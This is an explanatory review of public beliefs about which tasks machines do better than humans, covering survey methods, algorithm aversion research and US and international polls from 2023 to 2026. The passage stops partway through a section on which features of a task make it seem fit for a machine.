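# Which tasks the public thinks machines do better than people

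## How researchers measure beliefs about machines and people

People without training in artificial intelligence think machines are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 English-speaking adults, most of them from the United Kingdom, to rate machines on thirteen tasks, using a scale from 1 (worse than a human) through 3 (as good as a human) to 5 (better than a human). Weather prediction got the highest rating, about 3.8, and diagnosing mental illness got the lowest, about 1.9.

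A lay belief is something that people without special training in a field, or in AI, think is true of it. An automated system is any machine that makes or supports a decision, though respondents may see it called an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "AI", depending on the questionnaire. A relative capability rating is a person's answer to whether the machine does a task worse than, as well as or better than a human.

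### Capability, trust, preference and approval

A relative capability rating is a belief about whether machines or people do a task better. It can be wrong, and researchers could test it, for example by collecting a thousand forecasts from each and counting the errors. Studies often conflate this belief with trusting the machine, wanting it, or thinking it should be used at all. People who hold one of these attitudes usually hold the others, but not always.

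Trust is a readiness to rely on someone or something whose work one can't fully check. It depends largely, but not entirely, on competence. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that an AI agent may be competent and still serve the commercial goals of the company that provides it. A traveller who suspects an AI booking agent of steering her towards one airline could rate its ability highly but trust it very little.

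Preference is what a person would choose for themselves. The questionnaire in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes one item on whether human doctors will still be better than AI at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years, and another on whether the respondent would still want a human doctor to manage their own treatment. A respondent could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

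Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would then rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on the human alone and 81% wanted both. The 81% are hard to interpret because the question left open whether a radiologist and the tool together might do better than the tool alone. The 14% are easier to interpret because they chose the human alone while accepting, at least for the length of the question, that the machine was better.

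People may choose between a machine and a person for reasons other than accuracy. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who worried that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted it automated less.

Approval is a judgment about what institutions should be allowed to do, including to other people. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, release on parole or an earlier medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part in those decisions. Someone could believe that a program predicts reoffending better than a parole board and still think that a prisoner is owed a hearing before human beings.

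### Four ways to ask

Langer and colleagues used a scale on which respondents directly compare a machine with a human, giving one number per task. This makes tasks easy to rank, but each respondent has to decide whether "a human" means an expert or an ordinary person. The scale may also obscure what people think about the machine. Langer and colleagues randomly varied the system's name across ten terms, from "robot" to "sophisticated statistical model", and the capability ratings did not differ significantly. In a second study, 622 people each read about a single decision-maker, and the name did affect trust, with an "algorithm" trusted more than "artificial intelligence". The researchers suspect that when people explicitly compare a system with a human, they think of any system simply as "not a human". That is plausible, but the two studies also used different tasks and questions, which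 may explain the different results.

Researchers can instead ask for separate trust ratings, one for the human and one for the machine. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, examined trust in algorithms and in humans across a wide variety of tasks. Wheeler and colleagues also measured trust in humans and machines working together. They asked 289 US adults, all with some experience of AI, to judge nine scenarios each from a pool of 45, rating their trust in an AI agent, in a human worker and in the two as a team. Separate ratings show how much a person trusts each one, as well as the gap between them. A person who rates the machine 5 out of 7 and the human 7 has the same gap as a person who rates them 1 and 3, but trusts both much more.

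*The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) measured preferences with a slider. For each of seventeen tasks, 923 adults in German-speaking Switzerland moved a marker between "100% human (0% AI)" and "100% AI (0% human)". The software recorded the position from 0 to 100 without showing respondents the number. A marker at 50 could mean that the respondent wants humans and AI to share the work, doesn't care, or doesn't know.

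A version with graded answers removes some of this ambiguity. In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), respondents chose among full automation, an AI that leads while the human assists, a human who leads while the AI assists, and no AI. Neither version separates a wish for human involvement from a low opinion of the machine. To do that, the question has to hold capability fixed. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) did this by asking workers how much they wanted an AI to do a task, assuming it could do the task completely.

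Pollsters like short questions with few answer options, and they publish the share of people who chose each one. In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked US adults whether the AI of the day would do better, worse or about as well as "people whose job it is to" do eight things, including making a medical diagnosis and writing a song (*Questionnaire*, 2025). Respondents could also say they were not sure, which the five-point scale of Langer and colleagues does not allow. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, respondents compare AI with people a decade from now, on a five-step scale from much better to much worse. The two polls' results aren't directly comparable, because Pew's question is about the present and YouGov's calls for a forecast.

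Results depend just as much on which human the machine is compared with. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports a net score, the percentage who said AI was better minus the percentage who said it was worse. On thinking ability, AI scored +4 against the average person (33% minus 29%), +1 against the average college professor, and +45 against the average toddler.

### One respondent, four rankings

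Ines, an invented respondent, believes that software spots tumours on X-rays that radiologists miss. But she trusts a radiologist to phone her if something looks odd and to answer for a mistake, and she wants a doctor to do most of the reading. She thinks weather software is somewhat better than a human forecaster, and she's happy to leave forecasting to it. On staff rotas, she thinks a program is no better than her manager at fitting shifts together. She trusts him little because he has favourites, but she'd still like a person to have some say, since staff need someone to tell when a child is sick. She thinks a machine is hopeless at diagnosing mental illness and doesn't want one used for it at all.

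| Task | Capability (1–5) | Trust in machine / in human (1–7) | Slider (0 all human, 100 all AI) | Poll answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a chest X-ray | 5 | 5 / 6 | 40 | Better |
| Forecasting the weather | 4 | 6 / 5 | 90 | Better |
| Drawing up a staff rota | 3 | 4 / 2 | 60 | About the same |
| Diagnosing mental illness | 1 | 2 / 6 | 5 | Worse |

On the capability scale, the X-ray is Ines's top task for a machine. On the slider it comes third, behind the weather and the rota. Her trust ratings can be ranked in two ways. If the researcher uses only her trust in the machine, the weather comes first and the X-ray second. If the researcher uses the gap between her trust in the machine and in the human, the rota comes first, at +2, because she thinks so badly of her manager. In the poll, the X-ray and the weather tie. Her views are the same in every column. The X-ray moves most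 because her belief, trust and wishes differ on that task. They agree on mental illness, so it comes last on every measure.

The ranking of tasks can also depend on how researchers combine people's answers. Suppose 100 people judge two tasks. On task A, 40 say the machine is better, 20 say it is the same and 40 say it is worse. On task B, 30 say better, 60 the same and 10 worse. Task A ranks higher by the share who say "better" (40% to 30%), but task B ranks higher by net score, which is the share who say "better" minus the share who say "worse" (+20 to 0). Both rankings are correct, and a headline could use either.

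### Meehl's question

Interest in these beliefs began with a dispute among psychologists over whether formulas predict better than experts, decades before anyone polled the public on AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, for instance by adding up points for age and past offences. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts using their own judgment. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas outperformed the experts.

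Researchers made the comparison before Meehl, in studies of parole prediction that go back to the 1920s (Recht, 2025). According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, he put the question at the centre of applied psychology.

Recht also argues that statistical rules win almost by definition when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the score is an average over many cases. In an invented example, 30 of 100 parolees with identical records will break parole. A rule that predicts "will comply" for all of them makes 30 errors. An officer who knows only the same record, but has a bad feeling about 20 of them, will on average be right about 6 and wrong about 14. He also misses the other 24 violators, so he makes 38 errors. He can beat the rule only if his feeling tracks something he knows that the record lacks.

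Formulas kept doing well, including in later reviews of many more studies, but people kept declining to use them. Whether a formula is more accurate thus became a separate question from whether people want to use it. Twenty-five years after Meehl's book, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even a crude formula that gives every factor equal weight beats clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical data. He also used part of the article to answer technical, psychological and ethical objections to using such formulas for important social decisions.

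### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave resistance to algorithms its current name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have since applied the term well beyond that finding. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, collected two dozen published definitions that disagree with one another. Some scholars speak of aversion whenever people disapprove of an algorithm that might be better, and others only when the algorithm is recognisably better. Still other definitions require that people have seen the algorithm err, or that they discount a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a human.

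Filiz and colleagues count rejecting an algorithm as aversion only if the algorithm is better and the person knows it. In their experiment, participants learn that an algorithm performs a service successfully 70% of the time and a human expert 60% of the time, and they earn €4 if the service succeeds. Choosing the algorithm earns €2.80 on average and choosing the human €2.40, so anyone who picks the human knowingly gives up an average of 40 cents.

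In the broad sense, algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment over a machine's. In the strict sense, the person must also have learned that the machine is more accurate. The difference matters when interpreting capability ratings. A person who gives the machine a 1 for diagnosing mental illness and then goes to a psychiatrist is acting sensibly on her belief, so she isn't averse in the strict sense. If her belief is mistaken, good evidence might change both the belief and the choice, whereas a strictly averse person already has the evidence and still chooses the human.

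Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency: people give more weight to the same advice when they think it comes from a machine. The term is from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, who measured it by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears an algorithm advise 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. If the same advice from a human would have moved them only to 130, a weight of 0.3, the difference is algorithm appreciation. People can show appreciation even when both weights are low, as they are here. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from humans, even though they gave advice in general less weight than it deserved.

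Appreciation in this sense is relative. It concerns how people use advice, while aversion in the strict sense usually concerns which adviser they pick, so one person can show both. In a footnote, Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general.

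## A ranking of thirteen tasks, from weather to mental illness

People usually have some idea of how good a machine is at a job before they take or refuse its advice. The ratings Langer and colleagues collected rank thirteen tasks by how well people think machines do them, on the scale where 3 means as good as a human. About 310 of the 397 respondents (78%) came from the United Kingdom. Each respondent saw only one of the ten names for the system, so one judged how well a robot would predict the weather and another how well an algorithm would.

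The researchers collected the ratings before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so these respondents can't have been imagining ChatGPT when they thought of an AI making a diagnosis.

The table gives scores for seven of the thirteen tasks, including the highest and lowest. The scores are estimates from a statistical model, not raw averages.

| Task | Difference from face identification | Estimated score (1–5) |
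| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the weather | +0.11 | 3.78 |
| Identifying faces | 0 | 3.67 |
| Reading X-rays and MRI scans | −0.54 | 3.13 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | −1.07 | 2.60 |
| Recommending a medical treatment | −1.21 | 2.46 |
| Job interviews | −1.61 | 2.06 |
| Diagnosing mental illness | −1.73 | 1.94 |

Four of the other six tasks also scored above 3, so respondents on average rated machines better than people at seven tasks and worse at six.

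Medical tasks appear in both halves of the ranking. Respondents thought a machine slightly better than a human at reading a scan but worse at making a diagnosis, even though reading a scan is often a step towards one. They rated it lower still, at 2.46, for recommending treatment. The questionnaire called this task "therapy recommendations in medicine", meaning advice on which medical treatment to give, not psychotherapy.

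### How the model produces a score

Langer and colleagues used a mixed model, a kind of regression for data in which the same people answer many questions. Suppose an enthusiast gives machines a 5 for weather and a 3 for mental illness, and a sceptic gives them a 3 and a 1. Both put the two tasks two points apart. An ordinary regression would treat the four ratings as if they came from four unrelated people, and the general disagreement about machines would make the gap between tasks harder to detect. A mixed model gives each person a baseline, here one point above the average for the enthusiast and one point below it for the sceptic, which separates their general disagreement from the two-point gap between tasks.

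The model then builds each score by addition:

estimated score = constant + coefficient for the task + coefficient for the name

The constant, 3.671, is the estimated rating for identifying faces when the system is called "artificial intelligence", and the other coefficients are differences from it. The coefficient for diagnosing mental illness is about −1.73, so the estimated rating for an "artificial intelligence" doing that task is 3.671 − 1.73, or about 1.94. The coefficient for the weather is about +0.11, which gives 3.78. The estimate for a system with another name, such as "robot", also includes the coefficient for that name.

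The choice of face identification as the baseline is arbitrary and doesn't affect the scores, but it does affect what the significance tests mean. The test on the X-ray coefficient measures whether people rate machines differently on reading X-rays than on identifying faces. To find out whether people think machines are better than humans at reading X-rays, a researcher would have to test the X-ray score against 3.

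### How much weight the scores can bear

The four highest scores are statistically close, so another sample of people could easily rank those tasks in a different order. Weather scores only about a tenth of a point above face identification. The gap between weather and mental illness is 1.84 points, almost half the scale, and a new sample would be very unlikely to close it.

Scores near the midpoint are a poor guide to how many people prefer the machine. If 87 out of 100 people rate machines equal to humans at reading scans (3) and 13 rate them better (4), the average is 3.13. The average is also 3.13 if 50 people rate machines better (4), 37 rate them worse (2) and 13 rate them equal (3).

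The scores also depend on which humans respondents had in mind. Very few people can read an MRI scan, so the score would probably be much higher than 3.13 if respondents had compared the machine with an ordinary person. Most of them were probably thinking of a radiologist. The comparison is less clear for faces, because people are good at recognising friends but often bad at matching a stranger to a passport photo, and respondents might have had either task in mind. The ranking may therefore compare the machine with a trained professional on some tasks and with almost anybody on others.

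The participants were mostly British volunteers in an online study and weren't chosen to represent any country, so their answers are better evidence for the order of the tasks than for the exact score of any task.

### Does the name of the system matter?

Calling a system a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made no significant difference to how capable people rated it compared with a human. This is surprising because the name did change how people saw the system in other ways, including how complex they thought it was.

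Langer and colleagues' "not a human" explanation is that people pay less attention to the differences between machines when they compare a machine directly with a human. If someone asks whether a bicycle is faster than a train, it hardly matters whether the bicycle is a racer or a tourer. The researchers didn't test this explanation in this study, but it fits their second study, in which names affected trust.

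The study may also have been too small to detect modest effects. Every respondent rated the tasks, but each saw only one name, which leaves about 40 people per name. If people's personal baselines typically differ from the average by half a point, two groups of 40 would differ by around 0.11 through chance alone. The study could therefore easily have missed a real effect of 0.1 or 0.2, but not one as large as the gap between weather and mental illness.

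Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, found that wording did matter. They compared "algorithm" with "chatbot" in two studies, registering their plans before they collected the data. In the first, 115 people said whether they preferred advice from a human or from systems under various names, both for predicting stock prices, which the researchers classed as objective, and for measuring romantic attraction, which they classed as subjective. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of 568 people one of several names and a task, then measured their preferences and how much weight they gave the advice.

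People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice. The word "algorithm" had the advantage for both stock prices and romance, though one might have expected it to help with the first and put people off with the second.

The two teams' results don't contradict each other. Langer and colleagues asked how able a system is, while Chacon and colleagues asked whose advice people wanted and then watched how they used it. Still, the newer result is a little hard to reconcile with the "not a human" explanation, because human advice was one of the options in the first study and the names mattered anyway. Perhaps the names mattered because participants in that study considered several and could compare them. But that can't be the full explanation, because the second study assigned each person a name and "algorithm" still came out ahead.

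People may also infer what kind of system it is from the word used for it. Someone who hears that a "chatbot" predicts stock prices may picture a general-purpose program that makes conversation, whereas an "algorithm" sounds like something built for the job. If people picture the systems this way and have only the name to go on, it's reasonable for them to give the chatbot's advice less weight, at least until they know how accurate it is.

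A wording effect could change the scores without changing the ranking of tasks. If an unpopular name lowered every score in the table by 0.3, weather would fall to 3.48 and mental illness to 1.64, but the order would stay the same. Reading X-rays would drop from 3.13 to 2.83, however, leaving one fewer task at which people rate machines above humans. The order could change if a name lowered scores more on some tasks than on others, or if researchers used different names for different tasks. With the 0.3 penalty on weather alone, for example, weather would fall behind face identification.

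Chacon and colleagues found that the preference for "algorithm" didn't depend on how objective the task was, which is some evidence that changing the name moves tasks up or down together. But they covered only two tasks, stock prices and romantic attraction, and neither is close to diagnosing an illness.

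## What national polls show, and how answers moved from 2023 to 2026

Since ChatGPT came out, pollsters have asked Americans to make much the same comparison as Langer and colleagues' respondents, and they weight their samples to match the adult population. Weather forecasting still ranks near the top and psychotherapy near the bottom. Polls can also show how opinion has changed, but the changes are easy to misread because pollsters ask different questions.

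### Thirty tasks, ten years ahead

In June 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 2,000 US adult citizens how capable AI would be at 30 tasks "a decade from now", "compared to people who do these things professionally". Each respondent saw a random 15 of the tasks, so about 1,000 people rated each one on a five-step scale or said they weren't sure.

The table below gives the results from YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023). "Better" combines the "much better" and "somewhat better" answers, and "worse" combines the two answers at the other end of the scale.

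| Task | Better (%) | About equal (%) | Worse (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating languages | 55 | 20 | 16 |
| Predicting weather patterns | 46 | 22 | 16 |
| Tech support | 43 | 21 | 21 |
| Creating software | 42 | 24 | 17 |
| Market research | 41 | 24 | 20 |
| Designing buildings | 41 | 20 | 23 |
| Predicting stock-market trends | 39 | 25 | 17 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 37 | 20 | 28 |
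| Personalized content recommendations | 37 | 20 | 25 |
| Administrative tasks | 37 | 22 | 25 |
| Scientific research | 36 | 22 | 27 |
| Legal analysis | 34 | 22 | 28 |
| Managing social media accounts | 32 | 22 | 26 |
| Creating visual art | 30 | 24 | 28 |
| Driving cars | 30 | 20 | 33 |
| Customer service | 30 | 22 | 36 |
| Surgery | 27 | 17 | 35 |
| Writing news articles | 27 | 22 | 34 |
| University teaching | 24 | 22 | 38 |
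| Writing TV scripts | 22 | 22 | 37 |
| Choosing job candidates | 21 | 21 | 40 |
| Composing music | 21 | 22 | 36 |
| Running a business | 21 | 23 | 38 |
| Writing poetry | 21 | 21 | 39 |
| Writing novels | 19 | 20 | 42 |
| Cooking meals | 18 | 22 | 41 |
| Psychotherapy ("conducting therapy") | 16 | 19 | 46 |
| Complex ethical decisions | 16 | 18 | 49 |
| Emotional companionship | 14 | 15 | 55 |
| Child care or elder care | 12 | 17 | 55 |

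A majority expected AI to do better than professionals at only one of the 30 tasks, translation, and worse at only two, companionship and care. On 14 tasks, more people said "better" than "worse".

The margin of error for each task is nearly 4 points, so tasks close together in the ranking, such as software and building design, could easily swap places in another sample. Translation and child care are too far apart to do so.

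In its article on the poll, YouGov attributed the low scores to the emotional intelligence, ethical judgment and creative intuition those tasks require. That explanation fits the bottom four rows but doesn't fit cooking very well. Visual art is surely creative too, yet slightly more people expected AI to be better at it than expected it to be worse.

Langer and colleagues' respondents rated machines below humans at medical diagnosis, but YouGov's favored machines by 37% to 28%. The difference is most likely because YouGov asked about 2033.

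### The forecasts barely moved

YouGov asked 1,145 people the ten-year question again in March 2024 and 1,122 people in August 2025. Both polls covered 22 tasks, 19 of them from the original list. This table combines the 2023 results with those in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) and its 2025 poll.

| Task | Better, 2023 (%) | Better, 2024 (%) | Better, 2025 (%) | Worse, 2023 (%) | Worse, 2025 (%) |
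| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating languages | 55 | 57 | 57 | 16 | 14 |
| Predicting weather patterns | 46 | 47 | 48 | 16 | 17 |
| Creating software | 42 | 44 | 44 | 17 | 19 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 37 | 31 | 32 | 28 | 32 |
| Driving cars | 30 | 22 | 23 | 33 | 42 |
| Choosing job candidates | 21 | 16 | 18 | 40 | 44 |
| Psychotherapy | 16 | 11 | 16 | 46 | 51 |
| Complex ethical decisions | 16 | 12 | 13 | 49 | 58 |

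Between 2023 and 2025, the share who expected AI to be better rose on 6 of the 19 tasks, never by more than 2 points, stayed the same on 2 and fell on 11. Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, but the fall on driving, from 30% to 23%, probably isn't. The share who expected AI to be worse changed more, rising by 9 points each on driving, ethical decisions and running a business.

Nothing in the series suggests that Americans raised their expectations of AI, even though AI improved a great deal in those two years and the forecast date moved from 2033 to 2035, giving machines two more years to catch up. Part of the change in the forecasts may come from the format, since in 2023 each person rated 15 tasks from a longer and partly different list.

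### Gallup asks about the present

Gallup runs a yearly survey about business with Bentley University. In May 2023, it asked 5,458 US adults about nine tasks. The question, as quoted in eMarketer's *Humans are better than AI at performing these key tasks*, was "how well does artificial intelligence do the following compared with a person?" Gallup recruits its panel at random by phone and post, according to Bentley's release on PR Newswire (2023), whereas people sign up for YouGov's panel themselves.

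Most respondents thought AI was worse than a person at recommending whom a company should hire (69%), driving (68%) and giving medical advice (62%), according to Gallup (2023). Majorities thought it was at least as good as a person at customizing the content people see online (68%), recommending products (65%) and helping students with their studies (60%).

For *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults between May 4 and May 11. The share who said AI does worse than people had fallen since 2023 by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Subtracting these changes from the 2023 levels gives about 61% for driving and 57% for medical advice in 2026. The share for hiring stayed at about 69%.

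Most people who stopped saying AI was "worse" than people switched to "about the same". The share who said it was "better" hardly changed, except on homework and studying, where it rose from 26% to 29%. The change on driving was modest: over three years, about 7 in 100 Americans moved from "worse" to "about the same", and the share who said "better" did not rise.

Some people may also have answered "the same" because they didn't know. MediaPost's *Consumers See AI Helping With Online Content, Shopping Advice* reports that 38% said better, 30% the same and 32% worse on customizing online content in 2023. Those figures add up to 100%, so they include no "not sure" answers. In YouGov's 2023 poll, between 9% and 21% of people chose "not sure", depending on the task.

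Gallup's 2026 article says that Americans still think AI does worse than people on all the tasks Gallup asked about in both years. In the MediaPost figures, customizing content was already an exception in 2023, so Gallup's statement probably covers only a smaller set of tasks that it repeated.

### Why the two series don't make one trend

The share of Gallup's respondents who said that AI was worse than a person at driving fell from 68% in May 2023 to about 61% in May 2026. YouGov's 2023 forecasts can't be compared with the 2026 figures to show a trend, because YouGov asked about AI's ability in ten years and Gallup asked about its ability now. In June 2023, 33% of YouGov's respondents said that AI would be worse than professionals at driving in ten years. Comparing that with Gallup's 2026 figure would wrongly suggest that confidence in driverless cars had fallen sharply.

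YouGov also compares AI with professional drivers, who are presumably harder to beat than the "person" in Gallup's question. That should have made YouGov's respondents harsher on AI, yet only half as many rated it worse, so the ten-year horizon must matter a lot.

YouGov's August 2025 poll asked the same people to rate AI on ten tasks twice, once for "now" and once for a decade ahead. On every task, the share who said AI was better than people was 5 to 15 points lower for now than for ten years ahead. The share was 42% for now and 57% for the future on translation, 29% and 44% on software, and 11% and 16% on psychotherapy. For medical diagnosis, people split evenly on the future, with 32% saying AI would be better and 32% saying worse. For now, 43% said worse and 20% said better, which is much closer to what Langer and colleagues found.

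Answers also depend on the question's format. In another YouGov poll, Americans picked from a list the jobs they thought AI would do better than humans within five years, and only 20% picked software development. On YouGov's ten-year scale, 42% thought AI would be better at creating software. The shorter horizon explains some of the gap, and the list format probably explains some too, because skimming past an item counts as a no.

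### Facts, reasoning and creativity in July 2026

YouGov polled 1,110 US adult citizens from July 16 to 20, 2026. Like Gallup, it asked in the present tense, but about kinds of question instead of jobs. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse, and on creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. People who use AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on all three.

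The same poll shows how much people's feelings about the humans being compared with AI can affect their answers. Americans said that AI thinks better than the average person by 4 points, but better than Democrats by 13 points and better than Republicans by 15. Most Americans belong to or lean towards one of those parties, so the average person can't be much cleverer than both groups. More likely, respondents marked down the party they dislike.

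Answers about trust follow a similar order. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 people from March 31 to April 2, 47% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information, 38% to create original ideas, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical decisions.

In July, YouGov reported that only 11% trusted AI to make ethical decisions and 73% did not. Trust may not have halved in three months, because the two polls reported the answers differently. The spring poll offered four grades of trust, and 18% of people chose "a fair amount". Some of them might well say no if they had to choose between yes and no.

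### Outside the United States

Polls outside the United States mostly ask how AI will affect people's lives, and seldom whether it is better than a person at a given task. *AI or human touch* (Shah, 2023) describes an exception, a British YouGov survey that used a list of jobs similar to the American one. In that survey, 29% of Britons expected AI to outperform humans within five years at technical support, 28% at accounting, 28% at writing website copy and 26% at software development. The American figures were slightly lower for all four, between 20% and 27%.

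YouGov also asked people in 18 markets whether AI would make various experiences better in the next five years. Diagnosing medical conditions came first, at 43%, ahead of customer service (34%) and driving (30%). Medicine does better here than in most task comparisons, but this question is easier to say yes to. AI could improve a diagnosis by helping a doctor check a scan, without being better than the doctor.

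Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* summarises a spring 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. Worldwide, 59% said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%.

Countries differ in how much they expect from AI. In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of people expected it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their job better, compared with 40% worldwide. Indonesians might rank tasks in the same order as Americans, but they would probably give AI higher scores.

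### Able to do it, but not allowed to

Two surveys allow a rough estimate of how many people think AI is good at hiring but don't want it to make the decision. In 2026, about 31% of Gallup's respondents thought AI was at least as good as a person at recommending whom to hire. In a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 US adults that July, fewer than 10% would let AI make the final hiring decision without human supervision.

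If both samples represent the same public, at least 31 − 10 = 21% of adults think AI is at least as good as a person at picking recruits but wouldn't let it decide. The true number could be higher, because some people might let AI decide to save time or money even though they think it does the job worse. The estimate is rough, since recommending someone isn't the same as hiring them. Still, the belief that AI does the job worse can't be the only reason people don't want it to decide.

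People object less when a human keeps the final say. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would allow AI to assist with hiring decisions and 26% with parole decisions. Someone who thinks AI is worse than a recruiter could still reasonably accept it as a second reader of CVs, because an assistant doesn't need to be better than the person it helps.

Advertising shows a similar gap between what people think AI can do and whether they want it used, though much less is at stake. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was already at least as good as professionals at creating visual art, and 42% thought it was worse. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 49% had a negative view of companies using AI to create ads and 19% had a positive one.

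*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. Respondents said what kind of impact they expected AI to have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. For mental health and well-being, 17% expected a positive impact and 48% a negative one.

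A low score on mental health could mean that people think AI makes a bad therapist. It could equally mean that they worry about lonely teenagers talking to chatbots, however good the chatbots are. Even among people who used AI many times a month or almost every day, 45% were negative about mental health and 23% were positive. On medical research, 72% of these frequent users expected good things, compared with 31% of people who never used AI.

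### More capable and less popular

Americans' ratings of AI's ability in Gallup surveys rose slightly between 2023 and 2026, but Gallup described Americans as cooling toward AI in its article on the 2026 survey. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but remained above its 2023 level of 21%.

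YouGov's polls show a similar dip. The share who expected AI to have a positive effect on society was 29% in March 2024 and 32% in August 2025. It was 26% in January 2026, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026).

In 2023, Gallup found that 18- to 29-year-olds were much more likely than older people to rate AI as equal to or better than humans. But the share of this age group who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% that year to 47% in 2026. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that people under 30 use AI more than older people do but are more likely to expect it to harm society.

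The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. People who think AI does a job well may have more reason to fear it. Someone starting out in accounting, for example, may wonder who will hire her if she thinks AI does the books well. That link is a reasonable guess, but Gallup doesn't report whether the people who rate AI most highly are also the most worried about work.

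People also separate what AI can do from what its makers want. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of US adults said AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use in scientific and medical advances. 78% said the companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power. Since 71% and 78% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents said the companies were trying both to encourage these advances and to replace workers.

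Wider use hasn't made AI more popular either, even though frequent users view it more favorably than non-users do. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, frequent users split evenly on AI's impact on the country, 29% positive and 29% negative, while non-users were 9% positive and 54% negative. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

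Enthusiasts probably adopted AI first, and many later users had less choice. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Among daily users, 48% were worried about AI, about the same share as among adults in general.

Republicans have replaced Democrats as the party more confident in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the overall figure had stayed at 46%. In YouGov's July poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say that AI thinks better than most of the public figures on its list.

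Public opinion of AI may have stopped getting worse after the spring of 2026. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys the public about business, found that 56% were positive about AI's effect on worker productivity that summer, up 9 points since spring, and 50% were positive about its effect on job satisfaction, up 14 points. Both questions are about work, so people could be happier with AI at work and still dislike its effects elsewhere. Annenberg asked about the country as a whole, and the share who expected a negative impact fell from 42% in February and March to 39% in June and July, a change small enough to be chance.

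## Which features make a task seem fit for a machine

Pollsters have found that people are more willing to let a machine forecast the weather than make a hiring decision, but they rarely ask why. Psychologists and marketing researchers have looked for the features of a task that explain this preference. They have mostly studied perceived objectivity (how far people think a task rests on measurable facts rather than opinion or intuition) and perceived stakes (how much harm people think an error would do). A newer explanation is personal fit, the idea that people may want a human when the answer has to suit a particular person.

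The tasks at the top and bottom of the rankings fit all of these explanations, so comparing them doesn't show which features matter. A weather forecast rests on measurements, usually does little harm if it's wrong, and is the same for everyone in town. Diagnosing mental illness differs in all three ways. The informative tasks are those with a mix of these features, such as diagnosing a physical disease, which people see as a matter of fact but which is also risky and personal.

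### Facts and feelings

In their first study, Castelo and colleagues asked people how much they would trust a qualified human or an algorithm with 26 tasks, ranging from piloting a plane to recommending music. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), who later put the same tasks to language models in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, report that people trusted the human more on 20 of the 26 (77%). Michel and Siegrist name four tasks on which people trusted the algorithm more: predicting the stock market, forecasting the weather, analysing data and giving directions.

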